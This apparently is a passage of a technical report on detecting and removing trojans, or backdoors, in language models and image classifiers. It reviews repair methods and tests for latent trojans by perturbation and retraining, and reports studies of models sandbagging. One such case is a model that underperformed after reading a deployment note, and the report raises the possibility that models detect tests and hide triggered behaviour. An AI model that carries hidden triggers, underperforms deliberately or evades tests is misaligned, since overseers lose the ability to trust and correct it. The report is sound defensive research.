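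Unlearning the second trojan then suppressed most of the original trojans that had survived. Huang and colleagues tried two versions. In one, the agent learned to carry on with the user's task as if the trigger were absent, and the original trojan's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. In the other, the agent learned to say that it had noticed the trigger and then decline the harmful action, and the original trojan's success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

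After the second version of the training, the agents no longer acted on the planted trigger but still announced it every time, so a model can still recognise a trigger after the followup has stopped. In one model that had apparently recovered, traces of the original trigger were still visible in the middle layers.

Trojans were harder to remove when a model had several of them. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four original trojans in a model, planting another trojan on top stopped about 36% of them, compared with 56% for single trojans. Unlearning the added trojan brought the attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

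These experiments may overstate how well the method works. The trojans made the agent write a recognition phrase before acting, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. This gave the original and planted trojans a common step for the training to act on. A real attacker has no reason to make an agent announce its trigger. A limit of 5% is also lenient for an agent that can transfer money.

### Editing the weights with a known trigger

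A developer who knows the trigger can add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. Kim and colleagues tried this with 100 general instructions. The trojans' average success rate fell to just under 30% in both models, but the trojan that inserted a secret key into code still worked 84% to 92% of the time.

The likely reason is that this trojan also needs a request for code. Few if any of the 100 instructions would have included one, so the training almost never set the trojan off and had little to correct.

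Kim and colleagues' own method, called NEEDLE, edits the weights directly without any further training by gradients. It has four steps:

1. **Find the trojan's direction.** Run the model on 100 prompts with and without the trigger. At each layer, take the difference between the average activations, subtract the part that lies along the ordinary average, and scale the result to length 1. Call it b.
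2. **Find the directions that carry refusal.** Compare the activations for harmful requests that the model refused with those for requests that it obeyed. Keep the average difference and the three directions in which the individual differences vary most. These four directions form the columns of a matrix R.
3. **Edit the weights.** From layer 12 onwards, change the matrices through which the attention and feed-forward parts write to the residual stream, so that they no longer write along b but still write the same amount along the refusal directions.
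4. **Correct for drift.** An edit to one layer changes the inputs to later layers. After editing each layer, make a small further change to its feed-forward weights to restore the refusal signal, then move on to the next layer.

For a weight matrix W, the third step is

u = b − RRᵀb

W_new = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The vector u is the part of b at right angles to every refusal direction. Since bᵀu equals ‖u‖², bᵀW_new is zero, and the layer writes nothing along the trojan's direction. What the layer writes along the refusal directions stays the same, because Rᵀu is zero and so RᵀW_new equals RᵀW.

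The refusal directions need this protection because trojans overlap with them. When Kim and colleagues removed b from a Gemma model with an insult trojan and did not protect refusal, harmful answers rose by 14.0 percentage points. Protecting a single direction reduced the rise to 11.6 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.8 points.

The table compares NEEDLE with three other methods, with results averaged over six trojans. Each cell shows the result for Gemma first, then Qwen. Overwriting is the training with triggered prompts described above. CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its activations similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants trojans in copies of the model to find which parts they affect, suppresses those parts and then fine-tunes the model. Neither CROW nor BD-VAX needs the trigger.

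| Method | Attack success rate | Loss of general ability | Rise in harmful answers (points) | KL divergence on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | 1.7%, 5.0% | 0.5%, 0.7% | 4.0, −3.7 | 0.03, 0.11 |
| Overwriting | 29.4%, 29.6% | −0.7%, −1.9% | 6.0, 3.4 | 0.50, 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.0%, 63.3% | 14.8%, 4.5% | 19.8, 3.6 | 0.64, 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6%, 27.8% | −1.6%, −3.9% | 6.5, 1.4 | 0.73, 0.69 |

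The trojans' success rates were lowest after NEEDLE, which also changed the models' ordinary answers least. NEEDLE did especially well on the four secret-key trojans, none of which produced its followup in 200 coding prompts. That comparison was not quite fair to overwriting, because Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to find the secret-key trojan's direction for NEEDLE but used only the general instructions for overwriting.

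Qwen's harmful answers fell by 3.7 points on average, but only because of one trojan, for which they fell by 28.5 points. For the other five, they rose slightly on average.

Trojans that made the model refuse harmless requests were the hardest to remove. After removal, up to 6.5% of triggered prompts still produced a refusal in Gemma and 15.5% in Qwen. In these cases the trojan's direction lies mostly within the refusal directions that the method protects. In Qwen the cosine similarity between b and the protected directions averaged 0.86, which leaves u with a length of about 0.51. Because u is so short, the edit is about twice as large as it would be without the protection.

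Starting the edit at layer 12 is also a compromise, because anything that earlier layers have written along b stays in the residual stream. When Kim and colleagues edited every layer of the Gemma model with the insult trojan, the trojan's success rate fell from 3% to 0%, but the loss of general ability rose from 0.2% to 4.1%. With the normal range of layers, the trigger still pushed that model's activations slightly further along the refusal directions than ordinary prompts did, so the model had not entirely stopped responding to it.

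NEEDLE requires knowing the trigger and how the attacker inserts it. Kim and colleagues did not test it with the kind of approximate trigger that a search often returns. They also leave open whether a model could relearn the trojan after the edit.

### A routine for checking the repair

The table lists tests suggested by the failures in these studies. A developer should run each one before and after the repair, with the same prompts, settings and judge.

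| Input | What to measure | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger in many different prompts | How often the followup appears anywhere in the completion | The trojan still works, perhaps with normal text after the followup |
| The same triggered prompts | How often any other known trojan's followup appears, and whether the text is coherent | Rerouting, or garbled output |
| Near-triggers: fragments and variants of the trigger, and every string that worked in an earlier search | How often the followup appears | The repair has blocked only one form of the trigger |
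| The same prompts without the trigger | The false trigger rate, and how far ordinary answers have changed | The followup has spread to ordinary prompts, or the repair has altered normal behaviour |
| Standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and any special skill the model needs | The scores | General damage |
| Harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble them | The share that the model refuses | Weaker safeguards, or a model that refuses too much |

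The triggered prompts should cover every kind of task on which the trojan might work, and the developer should test them with both greedy decoding and the sampling settings that real users will have. The developer also needs enough prompts. Even the four perfect results for the secret-key trojans would not pass the 1% test for "removed", because 200 clean answers are consistent with a true followup rate of up to 1.5%.

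No row is enough by itself. When Iwahana and colleagues tested an older method called BEEAR on the Llama model with the random-string trigger, the attack success rate fell from 83.8% to 8.1%, but the model's helpfulness score also fell, from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. Their attack test counts any refusal as a success for the defence, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect result.

Refusals need particular care when the trojan produces them. Kim and colleagues found that a model with such a trojan could refuse harmful requests because of the trojan rather than its safeguards. Removing the trojan would then make the model look less safe, although its safeguards had not changed. They avoided this by adding harmful requests containing the trigger to the training data, with the model's normal refusals as answers, so that the trojan applied only to harmless requests. A developer with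 someone else's model cannot do that, but can compare its refusals with those of a reference model.

If nobody has found the trigger, the developer cannot run the tests that need it. As with searches, a partial substitute is to plant known trojans of the suspected kind in copies of the model, apply the same repair and count how many of the trojans stop working. The developer has to use copies because planting a trojan in the original model can itself remove or reroute the unknown one. The accuracy of the resulting estimate of how well the repair works depends on how well the developer has guessed what the attacker did.

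## Testing for a latent trojan by perturbing activations

A tester can perturb a model's activations during a run without changing its weights. If a followup that had stopped appearing comes back, the model may still contain the trojan in latent form. But the perturbation itself may have produced the followup, so a good test has to distinguish these two cases.

### What Hernandez's noise revealed

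Hernandez classed Charlie and Enter as learned because their followups sometimes appeared when random noise was added at one place in the activations. Hernandez called these appearances "reveals". But both followups also occasionally appeared without noise.

The published tables show whether noise made them more common. The counts below are out of 580 completions for each trigger in each condition.

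| Trigger | Exact followups without noise | Exact followups with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 531 | 74 |
| Beta | 549 | 142 |
| Enter | 37 | 7 |

The "reveals" are not evidence that noise brings out a latent trojan. The noise made Enter's followup about five times rarer, a drop far too large to be chance, so its "reveals" were probably followups that the noise had failed to suppress. Charlie's followup was too rare in both conditions, at about one in 580, to tell whether the noise changed its frequency. The "reveals" show that the model had stored both sentences, but ordinary sampling had already shown that.

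The noise also suppressed the injected trojans, so a tester who ran the model only under noise could conclude that a working trojan was weak.

The result depends heavily on where the noise is added. All seven of Enter's followups appeared with noise in the attention or feed-forward parts of a layer. None appeared in 120 completions with noise in the residual stream, though the unchanged model would have produced about eight in that many.

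The results also vary widely between small batches, so a single batch is unreliable. Hernandez ran six batches of ten completions of "Alpha" with the same noise in the attention part of the last layer. The average edit similarity to the followup ranged from 0.35 to 0.64 across the batches. Every batch contained at least one perfect copy of the followup and at least one completion that scored no better than an unrelated story.

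### Random, steering and optimised perturbations

A repair might leave the link between trigger and followup intact but train another part of the model to block it. Noise could then restore the trojan by disabling the blocking part, or weaken it by damaging the link. Charlie and Enter probably never had anything blocking them. Their links were weak from the start, so the noise was more likely to damage the links than to bring the followups back.

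Random noise is also an inefficient way to search for a trojan. A vector of 768 random numbers with standard deviation 1 has a length of about 28, but it typically pushes the activations by only about 1 in any particular direction. The push in a chosen direction exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws and 5 about once in 3.5 million. If triggering a trojan takes a push of 5 in one direction, a vector of length 5 can supply it, but noise more than five times as long almost never will. Stronger noise makes the right push more likely, but it also does more damage to everything else. In Hernandez's experiments, noise was already the most common cause of garbled output.

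For a more precise test, the tester adds a multiple of a steering direction to the activations during a run. The direction is the average change that the trigger makes to the activations, which Kim and colleagues used to edit the weights. A developer who kept a copy of the unrepaired model could calculate the direction from that copy and add it to the repaired model. If the followup returned, the repair must have left the later part of the trojan's route working.

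Steering works well for some behavioural followups, such as the switch to French in *LLM Forensics*. But that model could already write French, and a clean model might also switch to French if steered similarly.

An optimised perturbation is the most powerful kind. The tester uses gradients to find the vector that makes the followup most likely, much as the inner step of latent adversarial training looks for vectors that cause bad behaviour.

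| Perturbation | What the tester needs | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A way to recognise the followup | It rarely pushes in the right direction, and it can damage the trojan |
| Steering direction | Prompts with and without the trigger, ideally run through the unrepaired model | It may produce the same behaviour in a clean model |
| Optimised vector | The exact followup, or a way to score it | It can carry the followup itself |

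### Noise in the weights

The best evidence that noise can expose something hidden comes from adding it to a model's weights instead of its activations. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) studied models that sandbag, meaning they perform below their real ability on a test. Some were instructed to answer wrongly, and others were password-locked, meaning they were trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password.

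The researchers added random noise to the weights at around 100 strengths, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and calculated

improvement ratio = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

The table gives some of the results. The control was the same model with an ordinary prompt or, for the password-locked models, with the password.

| Model and test | Reason for doing badly | Improvement ratio | Ratio in the control |
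|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instructions | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | Password lock | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instructions | 1.18 | 1.07 |

A password-locked model resembles a model with a trojan, with the password as the trigger and the hidden ability as the followup. Adding noise to the model's activations brought out some of the hidden ability without the password.

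In another test, Mistral Large encountered a note saying that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well at mathematics. It solved two-thirds of 30 problems. Two versions with added noise each solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. If the noise had no effect and the model had a two-in-three chance of solving each problem, it would get a perfect score about five times in a million attempts. The noise probably stopped the model from acting on the note without reducing its mathematical ability.

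Tice and colleagues argue that the increases are distinctive enough to detect sandbagging without a control, but this holds only for the larger ratios. Because the ratio uses the best of several hundred noisy versions, chance alone can raise it above 1. One control reached 1.14, close to the 1.18 for Llama-3-8B on hazardous knowledge.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later replicated the effect on models instructed to do badly, by adding noise to small adapters instead of to all the weights. Work on perturbing activations is less developed. Tice and colleagues cite preliminary results in which Clymer and colleagues perturbed activations to help identify models that were only pretending to be aligned.

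Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when noise disrupts the hiding more than the behavior being hidden. They expect it to work less well on harder tasks that depend on more fragile abilities. A trojan may be similarly fragile, because a model may learn a nonsense sentence from only a few dozen examples, whereas its school mathematics draws on a great deal of training. A single wrong token also spoils an exact followup, while accuracy on a test can recover gradually.

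### Reactivating trojans in repaired image classifiers

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) tested whether repairing an image classifier leaves its trojan latent. They planted trojans with seven attacks, repaired the networks with six published methods and then optimised a small change to the trigger. The same change had to work on every picture, and it could alter each pixel value by at most 0.05, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. They changed the input rather than the activations, but the weights stayed fixed, so the results raise the same question of interpretation.

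The table gives average attack success rates for four of the repair methods, with a ResNet-18 network and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Before any repair, the average was 98.3%.

| Repair method | Original trigger after repair | Altered trigger after repair |
|---|---|---|
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% |
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the original trojans lay dormant in the repaired networks. To support this, they introduced the backdoor existence coefficient, which measures how closely a repaired network still responds to the trigger as the trojaned network did. They calculated it in three steps:

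1. In each layer of the trojaned network, find the neurons whose activity is most closely tied to the trigger.
2. Record the activations of the neurons in the same positions in the trojaned network A, the repaired network D and a clean network C, using pictures with the trigger.
3. Compare the networks layer by layer with centred kernel alignment, a measure of similarity that equals 1 when two sets of activations are identical.

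If S(D, A) is the similarity between D and A in one layer, and N is the number of layers, then

backdoor existence coefficient = (1/N) × sum over the layers of [S(D, A) − S(C, A)] / [S(A, A) − S(C, A)]

The trojaned network scores 1 and the clean network scores 0. Repaired networks often scored high even when the original trigger almost never worked, and FST's scores were notably high. For most of the attacks, the altered trigger also worked better on networks with higher scores.

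But the coefficient may overstate how much of the trojan survives. A repaired network starts out as a copy of the trojaned one, so the two would have similar activations even if the repair had removed the trojan completely. A clean network trained separately wouldn't have this similarity, since the neuron in a given position could do something quite different. Repeating the comparison on pictures without the trigger would show how much of the coefficient comes from the repaired network having started as a copy. A high coefficient also doesn't show that the trigger can still cause the followup, because the agents repaired by Huang and colleagues could announce a trigger without acting on it.

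In the more important check, Zhu and colleagues ran the same optimisation on networks that never had a trojan, and it often produced an altered trigger that worked.

| Network and pictures | Categories | Success in clean networks | Success in repaired networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 43 | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 39.8% | 71.0% |
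| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| Average | | 61.7% | 79.3% |

The rise from 2.4% to 96.5% after FST is therefore much weaker evidence of a surviving trojan than it first appears. With the same type of network and the same pictures, the optimisation succeeded 85.0% of the time when there was no trojan to reactivate. Only the remaining 11.5 percentage points are evidence that something was left behind. Repaired networks were more vulnerable in all four comparisons, so some of the trojans probably survived in part, but much of the success came from the altered trigger itself.

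For ResNet-18, the optimisation succeeded less often in clean networks when there were more categories. Picking one category out of 200 takes 7.6 bits of information, compared with 3.3 bits for one out of 10, so the altered trigger had to carry more information. Three image datasets are too few to establish a general rule, especially as they also differ in other ways.

The limit on the size of the change also matters, because the test can distinguish repaired networks from clean ones only at intermediate limits. The altered trigger rarely worked when the limit was small enough. With a large enough limit, it worked almost every time on every repaired network, and it would presumably do the same on clean ones.

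### When the perturbation carries the followup

A language model's followup can contain far more information than a choice among 200 categories, but a vector of activations can hold far more too. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed the activations at the start of a text to force models to continue it with a chosen sequence of tokens. Changing the activations of just one token could dictate up to about 100 tokens exactly. Fort's theory gives the maximum length as

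tokens controlled = d × p / (χ × log₂ V)

Here d is the number of activations in the vector, p is the number of bits used to store each one, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The number of bits the tester must control in the vector to fix one bit of the output is χ, which Fort measured at between 16 and 25. For a vector of 768 16-bit numbers and GPT-2's vocabulary, the formula gives 31 to 49 tokens, or roughly 490 to 770 bits.

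Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, put a single optimised vector before a text and kept the model's weights frozen. They measured

information supplied = bits needed to encode the text without the vector − bits needed with it

Pythia-160M, whose vectors also have 768 numbers, could reproduce 80 tokens of text from a book, and the vector supplied 396 bits on average. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens. The limit depended on how unpredictable the text was, not on its length.

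The method also worked on texts that the models could not have memorised. A vector got Pythia-160M to reproduce 65 tokens of randomly chosen words, and the method worked equally well on books and on fan fiction published after the models were trained. Finding a vector that makes a model write a particular sentence is therefore no reason, by itself, to think the sentence was already in the model.

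An illustrative example shows how much the choice of perturbation matters. Suppose a followup has 15 tokens, and an untouched model gives each of them a probability of 1/256, which is 8 bits of surprise per token. The probability of the whole followup is

(2⁻⁸)¹⁵ = 2⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶

If a tester draws a million completions under random noise and the followup appears once, the suspect model must have stored the sentence, because the probability of the untouched model producing it by chance in that many draws is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Eliciting the followup with an optimised vector is weaker evidence, because the vector could plausibly make even the untouched model write the whole sentence. The followup contains only 120 bits, less than a third of what a 768-number vector supplied to Pythia-160M.

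The calculation for random noise assumes that noise does not favour the followup. This is reasonable for a sentence about a great silence, but not for a followup that repeats one word, because adding noise often makes models repeat a word anyway. Applying the same noise to a reference model would reveal this problem.

Random noise is still good evidence even if the tester tries many draws and keeps the best one. Picking one vector out of a million supplies at most 20 bits of information, which leaves 100 of the 120 bits unexplained.

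The same reasoning suggests ways to make optimised vectors more informative:

- **Change fewer numbers.** Fort found that the length of text a perturbation can control falls in proportion to the share of the vector that the tester may change. Ten numbers chosen at random in advance could supply about 10 bits at most. If they were enough to bring out the 120-bit followup, the model must have supplied nearly all of it.
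- **Use one vector for several trojans.** Suppose a model has five trojans like the one in the example. A single vector that made each trigger produce its own followup would have to carry up to 600 bits, more than Pythia-160M's average for either books or random words.
- **Optimise text instead.** In a model with 70 million weights, Fort needed about eight tokens of input text to control one token of output, compared with 1/24 of a token's activations. At that rate, forcing a 15-token sentence would take a prompt of around 120 tokens. If a five-token string brings out the whole sentence, it is probably drawing on something the model has stored.

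None of this helps much when the followup is a simple behaviour, such as refusing a request. Whether a model refuses is about one bit of information, which almost any perturbation can carry, and random noise might cause a refusal by accident. The only useful evidence is then a difference in refusal rates between the suspect model and a reference model.

### A protocol for the test

This report defines a latent trojan by comparing the suspect model with a reference model under the same perturbation. For random noise, this can mean using the same distribution and strength. But a vector optimised on one model may be meaningless in another, because the two can use different directions for the same idea. For optimised vectors, the tester should instead run the same optimisation separately on each model, with the same size limit and number of steps.

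Let R be the followup rate under a perturbation. The effect of the trigger in one model is

trigger effect = R with the trigger − R without the trigger

and the evidence for a latent trojan is

excess effect = trigger effect in the suspect model − trigger effect in the reference model

The following procedure measures it:

1. **Choose the comparison models.** Besides the same clean training, the reference model should if possible have had the same repair as the suspect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* similarly compared password-locked models with unlocked versions of themselves. The tester also needs a positive control, which is a model with a known trojan that ordinary prompts no longer bring out but that some other method can. If the test can't find that trojan, its failure to find one in the suspect means little.
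2. **Fix the places and sizes in advance.** Sizes should be relative to the usual length of the activations at each place, because the same noise can be trivial in one layer and destructive in another. The model should still write normal text at the largest size.
3. **Add a random baseline.** For every optimised vector, the tester should also try many random vectors of the same length. If these work just as well, the optimisation has found nothing special.
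4. **Separate the prompts.** The tester should optimise each vector on some prompts and measure its effect on others.
5. **Vary the trigger.** Each perturbation should run with the suspected trigger, without it, and with any other known triggers. Otherwise, a perturbation that produces one particular sentence after every input could look like a restored link.
6. **Draw enough completions.** Ruling out a 1% rate still takes 299 completions, each with fresh noise. If the tester tries 20 settings and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one, so any positive result needs confirmation on new completions.

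For optimised vectors, another useful measurement is the smallest size at which the followup appears in half of the completions. If the suspect model needs a much smaller vector than several reference models do, part of the followup probably comes from the model rather than the vector.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Random noise brings back a long exact followup, mainly after the trigger, and never does so in the reference models | Strong evidence of a latent trojan |
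| Random noise brings back the followup equally often with and without the trigger | The model still stores the words, but the test has not shown a link |
| Optimised vectors bring back the followup at much smaller sizes in the suspect than in the reference models | Evidence that the model still stores something of the trojan, and of a link if this happens mainly with the trigger |
| Optimised vectors work at similar sizes in all the models | No evidence either way |
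| The followup returns in the positive control but not in the suspect | Evidence against a latent trojan that these perturbations can reach |
| The followup returns in neither | The test is too weak |

### What a negative result leaves open

A negative result applies only to the perturbations tested. A trojan might need changes in several layers at once, or at the position of a particular token. It might also respond only on certain kinds of prompt, like the secret-key trojan that worked only on requests for code.

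A model can also resist perturbations in general without having lost the trojan. When Zhu and colleagues tried to reactivate one type of trojan after repair with i-BAU, their altered trigger worked only 21.8% of the time, compared with 85.0% in clean networks of the same type. This suggests that the repair made the network harder to perturb, because removing the trojan alone should have left the rate close to the clean one. It also fits Zhu and colleagues' observation that i-BAU resembles adversarial training. The same could happen to a language model after latent adversarial training, so the tester should include layers and kinds of perturbation that the repair did not use.

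The model might also detect the test and behave differently. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) raises this possibility in its title. Dropout sets some activations to zero at random. An attacker could perhaps train a model to withhold the followup whenever it detects such interference, although a model as simple as Hernandez's GPT-2 is unlikely to do this without such training.

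Perturbation tests are also much weaker when the trojan is unknown. A tester who doesn't know the followup has no target for optimising a vector, and may not recognise a strange command that appears under noise. If the trigger is unknown, the tester can look for a stored followup but can't test its link to the trigger.

Finally, the weights may hold remnants of a trojan that a little further training could turn into a followup, even though no perturbation of a reasonable size can.

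## Testing for a latent trojan by retraining the model

A tester can look for such remnants by training a copy of the repaired model on a few poisoned examples and measuring how soon the followup returns. If it returns much sooner than a model without the trojan would learn it, the repair probably left part of the trojan in place.

### Relearning speed

Training can give a trojan to any model, so the return of the followup means nothing by itself. The tester has to compare the repaired model with a reference model that goes through the same retraining. One way to express relearning speed is to count examples:

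relearning cost = smallest number of poisoned examples after which the trigger produces the followup at least 80% of the time

saving = 1 − relearning cost of the repaired model / relearning cost of the reference model

A saving near 0 means the repaired model learns the trojan no faster than the reference model, and a saving near 1 means the repaired model needs hardly any poisoned examples to learn it. The saving is negative if the repaired model learns more slowly. Both models need the same clean examples, number of passes through the data and training settings. Each test with a different number of poisoned examples must start from fresh copies of both models.

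The number of poisoned examples used in retraining should start at zero. Hu and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning alone could make a planted trojan much more active. A followup that returns without any poisoned examples is better evidence of a latent trojan than fast relearning is, because the retraining has not taught it.

Researchers who study unlearning often count training steps instead of examples. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) calls this measure relearning time and argues that its main weakness is the lack of a reliable baseline. If a model recovers a fact after 50 steps, researchers can't tell from that number alone whether the fact was hidden or gone. They would need to compare it with a similar model that never saw the fact in pre-training, which rarely exists. Trojans planted in a laboratory are easier to study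 because researchers can train a comparable model without the trojan.

### Classifiers that relearned from a handful of pictures

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran this comparison on image classifiers. In one set of experiments, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and poisoned 5% of the training pictures, or about 2,500. They used four attacks, repaired the networks with five published methods, and then trained each repaired network for five passes through 1,000 pictures. Almost all of these pictures were clean. The number of poisoned ones depended on the attack:

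- One for Blended, which lays faint noise over the whole picture.
- Two for LC, which leaves the poisoned pictures correctly labelled.
- Five for BadNet, which adds a small patch.
- Ten for SSBA, which gives every picture its own trigger.

The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four attacks.

| Network | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired with ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
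| Repaired with FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Repaired with BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Repaired with FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Repaired with i-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Exactly purified | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Never had a trojan | 0.7% | 2.7% |

A single poisoned picture raised the success rate of the Blended trojan from 0.8% to 99.9% in the network repaired with FST, but only from 0.9% to 8.1% in the clean network. This difference is much better evidence of a latent trojan than Zhu, Liang and Wu got from altered triggers, which often worked in clean networks too.

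The experiment does not show how many fewer poisoned pictures the repaired networks needed than the clean one, because Min and colleagues tested only one number of pictures per attack. They kept the numbers small partly because more pictures would have taught the clean network the trojan too. They report that using ten BadNet pictures instead of five would have significantly raised the attack's success rate on the clean network. For that attack, the repaired networks therefore needed at most five pictures, and the clean network needed more than five, but perhaps not many more.

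As a control, Min and colleagues made the exactly purified networks by training the trojaned networks on pictures that had the real trigger but the correct labels. A defender can do this only if they know the trigger. The purified networks resisted retraining about as well as the clean one. That may not mean the trojan was gone, because purification also trains a network to classify triggered pictures correctly, and the few poisoned pictures used in retraining then have to reverse that training.

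To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each trojaned network with those of its repaired version:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × trojaned weights + t × repaired weights

After exact purification, the trigger stayed ineffective until more than 80% of the mixture came from the trojaned network. After the other repairs, it worked more than 20% of the time once the trojaned network supplied more than half of the mixture. The paper concludes that most repairs stop too early, when the trigger no longer works but the weights are still close to the trojaned ones. A little retraining can then restore the trojan.

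Path-aware minimisation (PAM) is a repair designed to test this explanation. At each training step, it calculates the gradient at a point slightly closer to the trojaned weights, which drives the network further away from them. PAM uses reconstructed triggers, since a defender would not have the real ones. After the same retraining, the average attack success rate was only 4.6%, which supports the explanation, at least for these four attacks.

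### When the control relearns too

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested PAM against a wider range of attacks in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*. They wanted to make a network forget its trojan through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. They argue that the repair should change the weights in the opposite direction to the change that created the trojan, and at right angles to the changes that taught the normal task.

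Under one definition, unlearning is complete if the repaired network gives the same outputs as a clean network on both clean and triggered pictures. This definition covers only outputs, so a network with a latent trojan could meet it. Retraining is therefore a useful additional test.

Their own repair, BI-BAU, creates pictures that set off the trojan but still show their original subject, then trains the network to label them correctly. The table gives average success rates for ten attacks on ResNet-18, with one, two or five poisoned pictures in the retraining.

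| Repair | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU, without knowing the attacker's target category | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Training on the real trigger with correct labels | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Zhu, Wei and colleagues conclude that BI-BAU removes trojans almost thoroughly, because its average result is close to the idealised control's. But in eight of the ten attacks, the trojan came back more strongly after BI-BAU than in the control. For an attack called SIG, the rate after retraining was 33.8% with BI-BAU and 0% in the control. BI-BAU also reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 90.3% to 84.2%, while the control's accuracy was 87.4%.

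The averages are close only because the control did badly on two attacks. With Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection, retraining on two poisoned pictures raised the attack's success rate on the control from 2.6% to 70.8%. Perhaps training on the real trigger had left this trojan latent, or perhaps any network would learn it from two pictures. Retraining a clean network on the same pictures could show which explanation is right. Zhu, Wei and colleagues report that clean networks were highly resistant to retraining, but they give no clean network's result for Refool alongside the results for repaired networks.

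Relearning results from different papers are also hard to compare. After repair with PAM, five BadNet pictures restored the trojan to at most 3.9% in Min and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks, but to 58.1% in Zhu, Wei and colleagues' network. The number of clean pictures may explain part of the gap, because with fewer of them the poisoned ones make up more of the retraining data. Zhu, Wei and colleagues describe adding clean pictures equal to 0.02% of the training set, which would be ten, although this could be a misprint for the 2% that Min and colleagues used. Every relearning test therefore needs a reference model retrained in the same way.

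### Re-poisoning a vision-language model

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models that write text about pictures. They planted trojans in LLaVA-1.5-7B by fine-tuning its adapter, the part that connects the image encoder to the language model. They poisoned about 300 of the 3,000 training examples. When a picture contained the trigger, the model wrote "you have been hacked lol".

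Their repair, OrthoPurify, needs the adapter's weights from before the suspect fine-tuning. It compares the weight change from that fine-tuning with the change from a few steps of clean fine-tuning. Most of the main directions in the two changes roughly agree, but a few are almost at right angles to anything in the clean change. If ΔW is the suspect change and the columns of D are these unusual directions, the repaired weights are

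W_repaired = W − ΔW D Dᵀ

This stopped the followup completely in the main tests. The researchers then trained the repaired models on between 10 and 500 new poisoned examples. In models repaired with two pruning methods, Fine-Pruning and CLP, the trojan returned to high success rates with as few as 50 examples. It came back substantially more slowly after OrthoPurify.

Only the comparison with Fine-Pruning is a fair test of relearning, because the models repaired with CLP still had trojans that often worked. Before the new poisoning, CLP had left the success rates of the two trojans at 59.8% and 50.6%, while Fine-Pruning had cut them to 0.6% and 3.7%.

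Yang and colleagues infer that an attacker would have to rebuild the trojan from scratch after OrthoPurify. Their results do not establish this, because they did not include a model that had never had the trojan in the comparison. The trojan's slow return shows that OrthoPurify removed something that Fine-Pruning left, but some of the trojan may remain. When they kept only the unusual directions and discarded the rest of the fine-tuning, the trojan rarely worked, so it must also have relied on directions that OrthoPurify leaves in place.

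### Retraining on some of what was removed

Knowing exactly which examples were poisoned does not guarantee that a developer can repair the model by making it unlearn them. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several practical unlearning methods and found that they failed to undo several types of poisoning. They concluded that the methods show some promise but currently offer little benefit over retraining the model without the poisoned data. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers whose owners knew which examples were poisoned, and found that the results varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings.

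Even when unlearning appears to work, the model may only have learned to hide what it knows. Deeb and Roger designed a test for this that does not depend on relearning speed:

1. Choose facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

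The retraining contains no information about the facts in the final test. If the model gets them right again, they must still have been in its weights. Retraining on some facts can bring back others if the unlearning mainly taught the model a general habit of withholding such facts. The score is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts / accuracy of the original model on the same facts

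after both models have had the same retraining.

They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and similar models, then retrained the models on 628 facts and tested them on 157. When the unlearning had done little harm to a model's other abilities, the recovery rate for facts learned in pre-training, such as the years of historical events, was at least 88% for every method, so the unlearning had hidden most of these facts rather than erased them.

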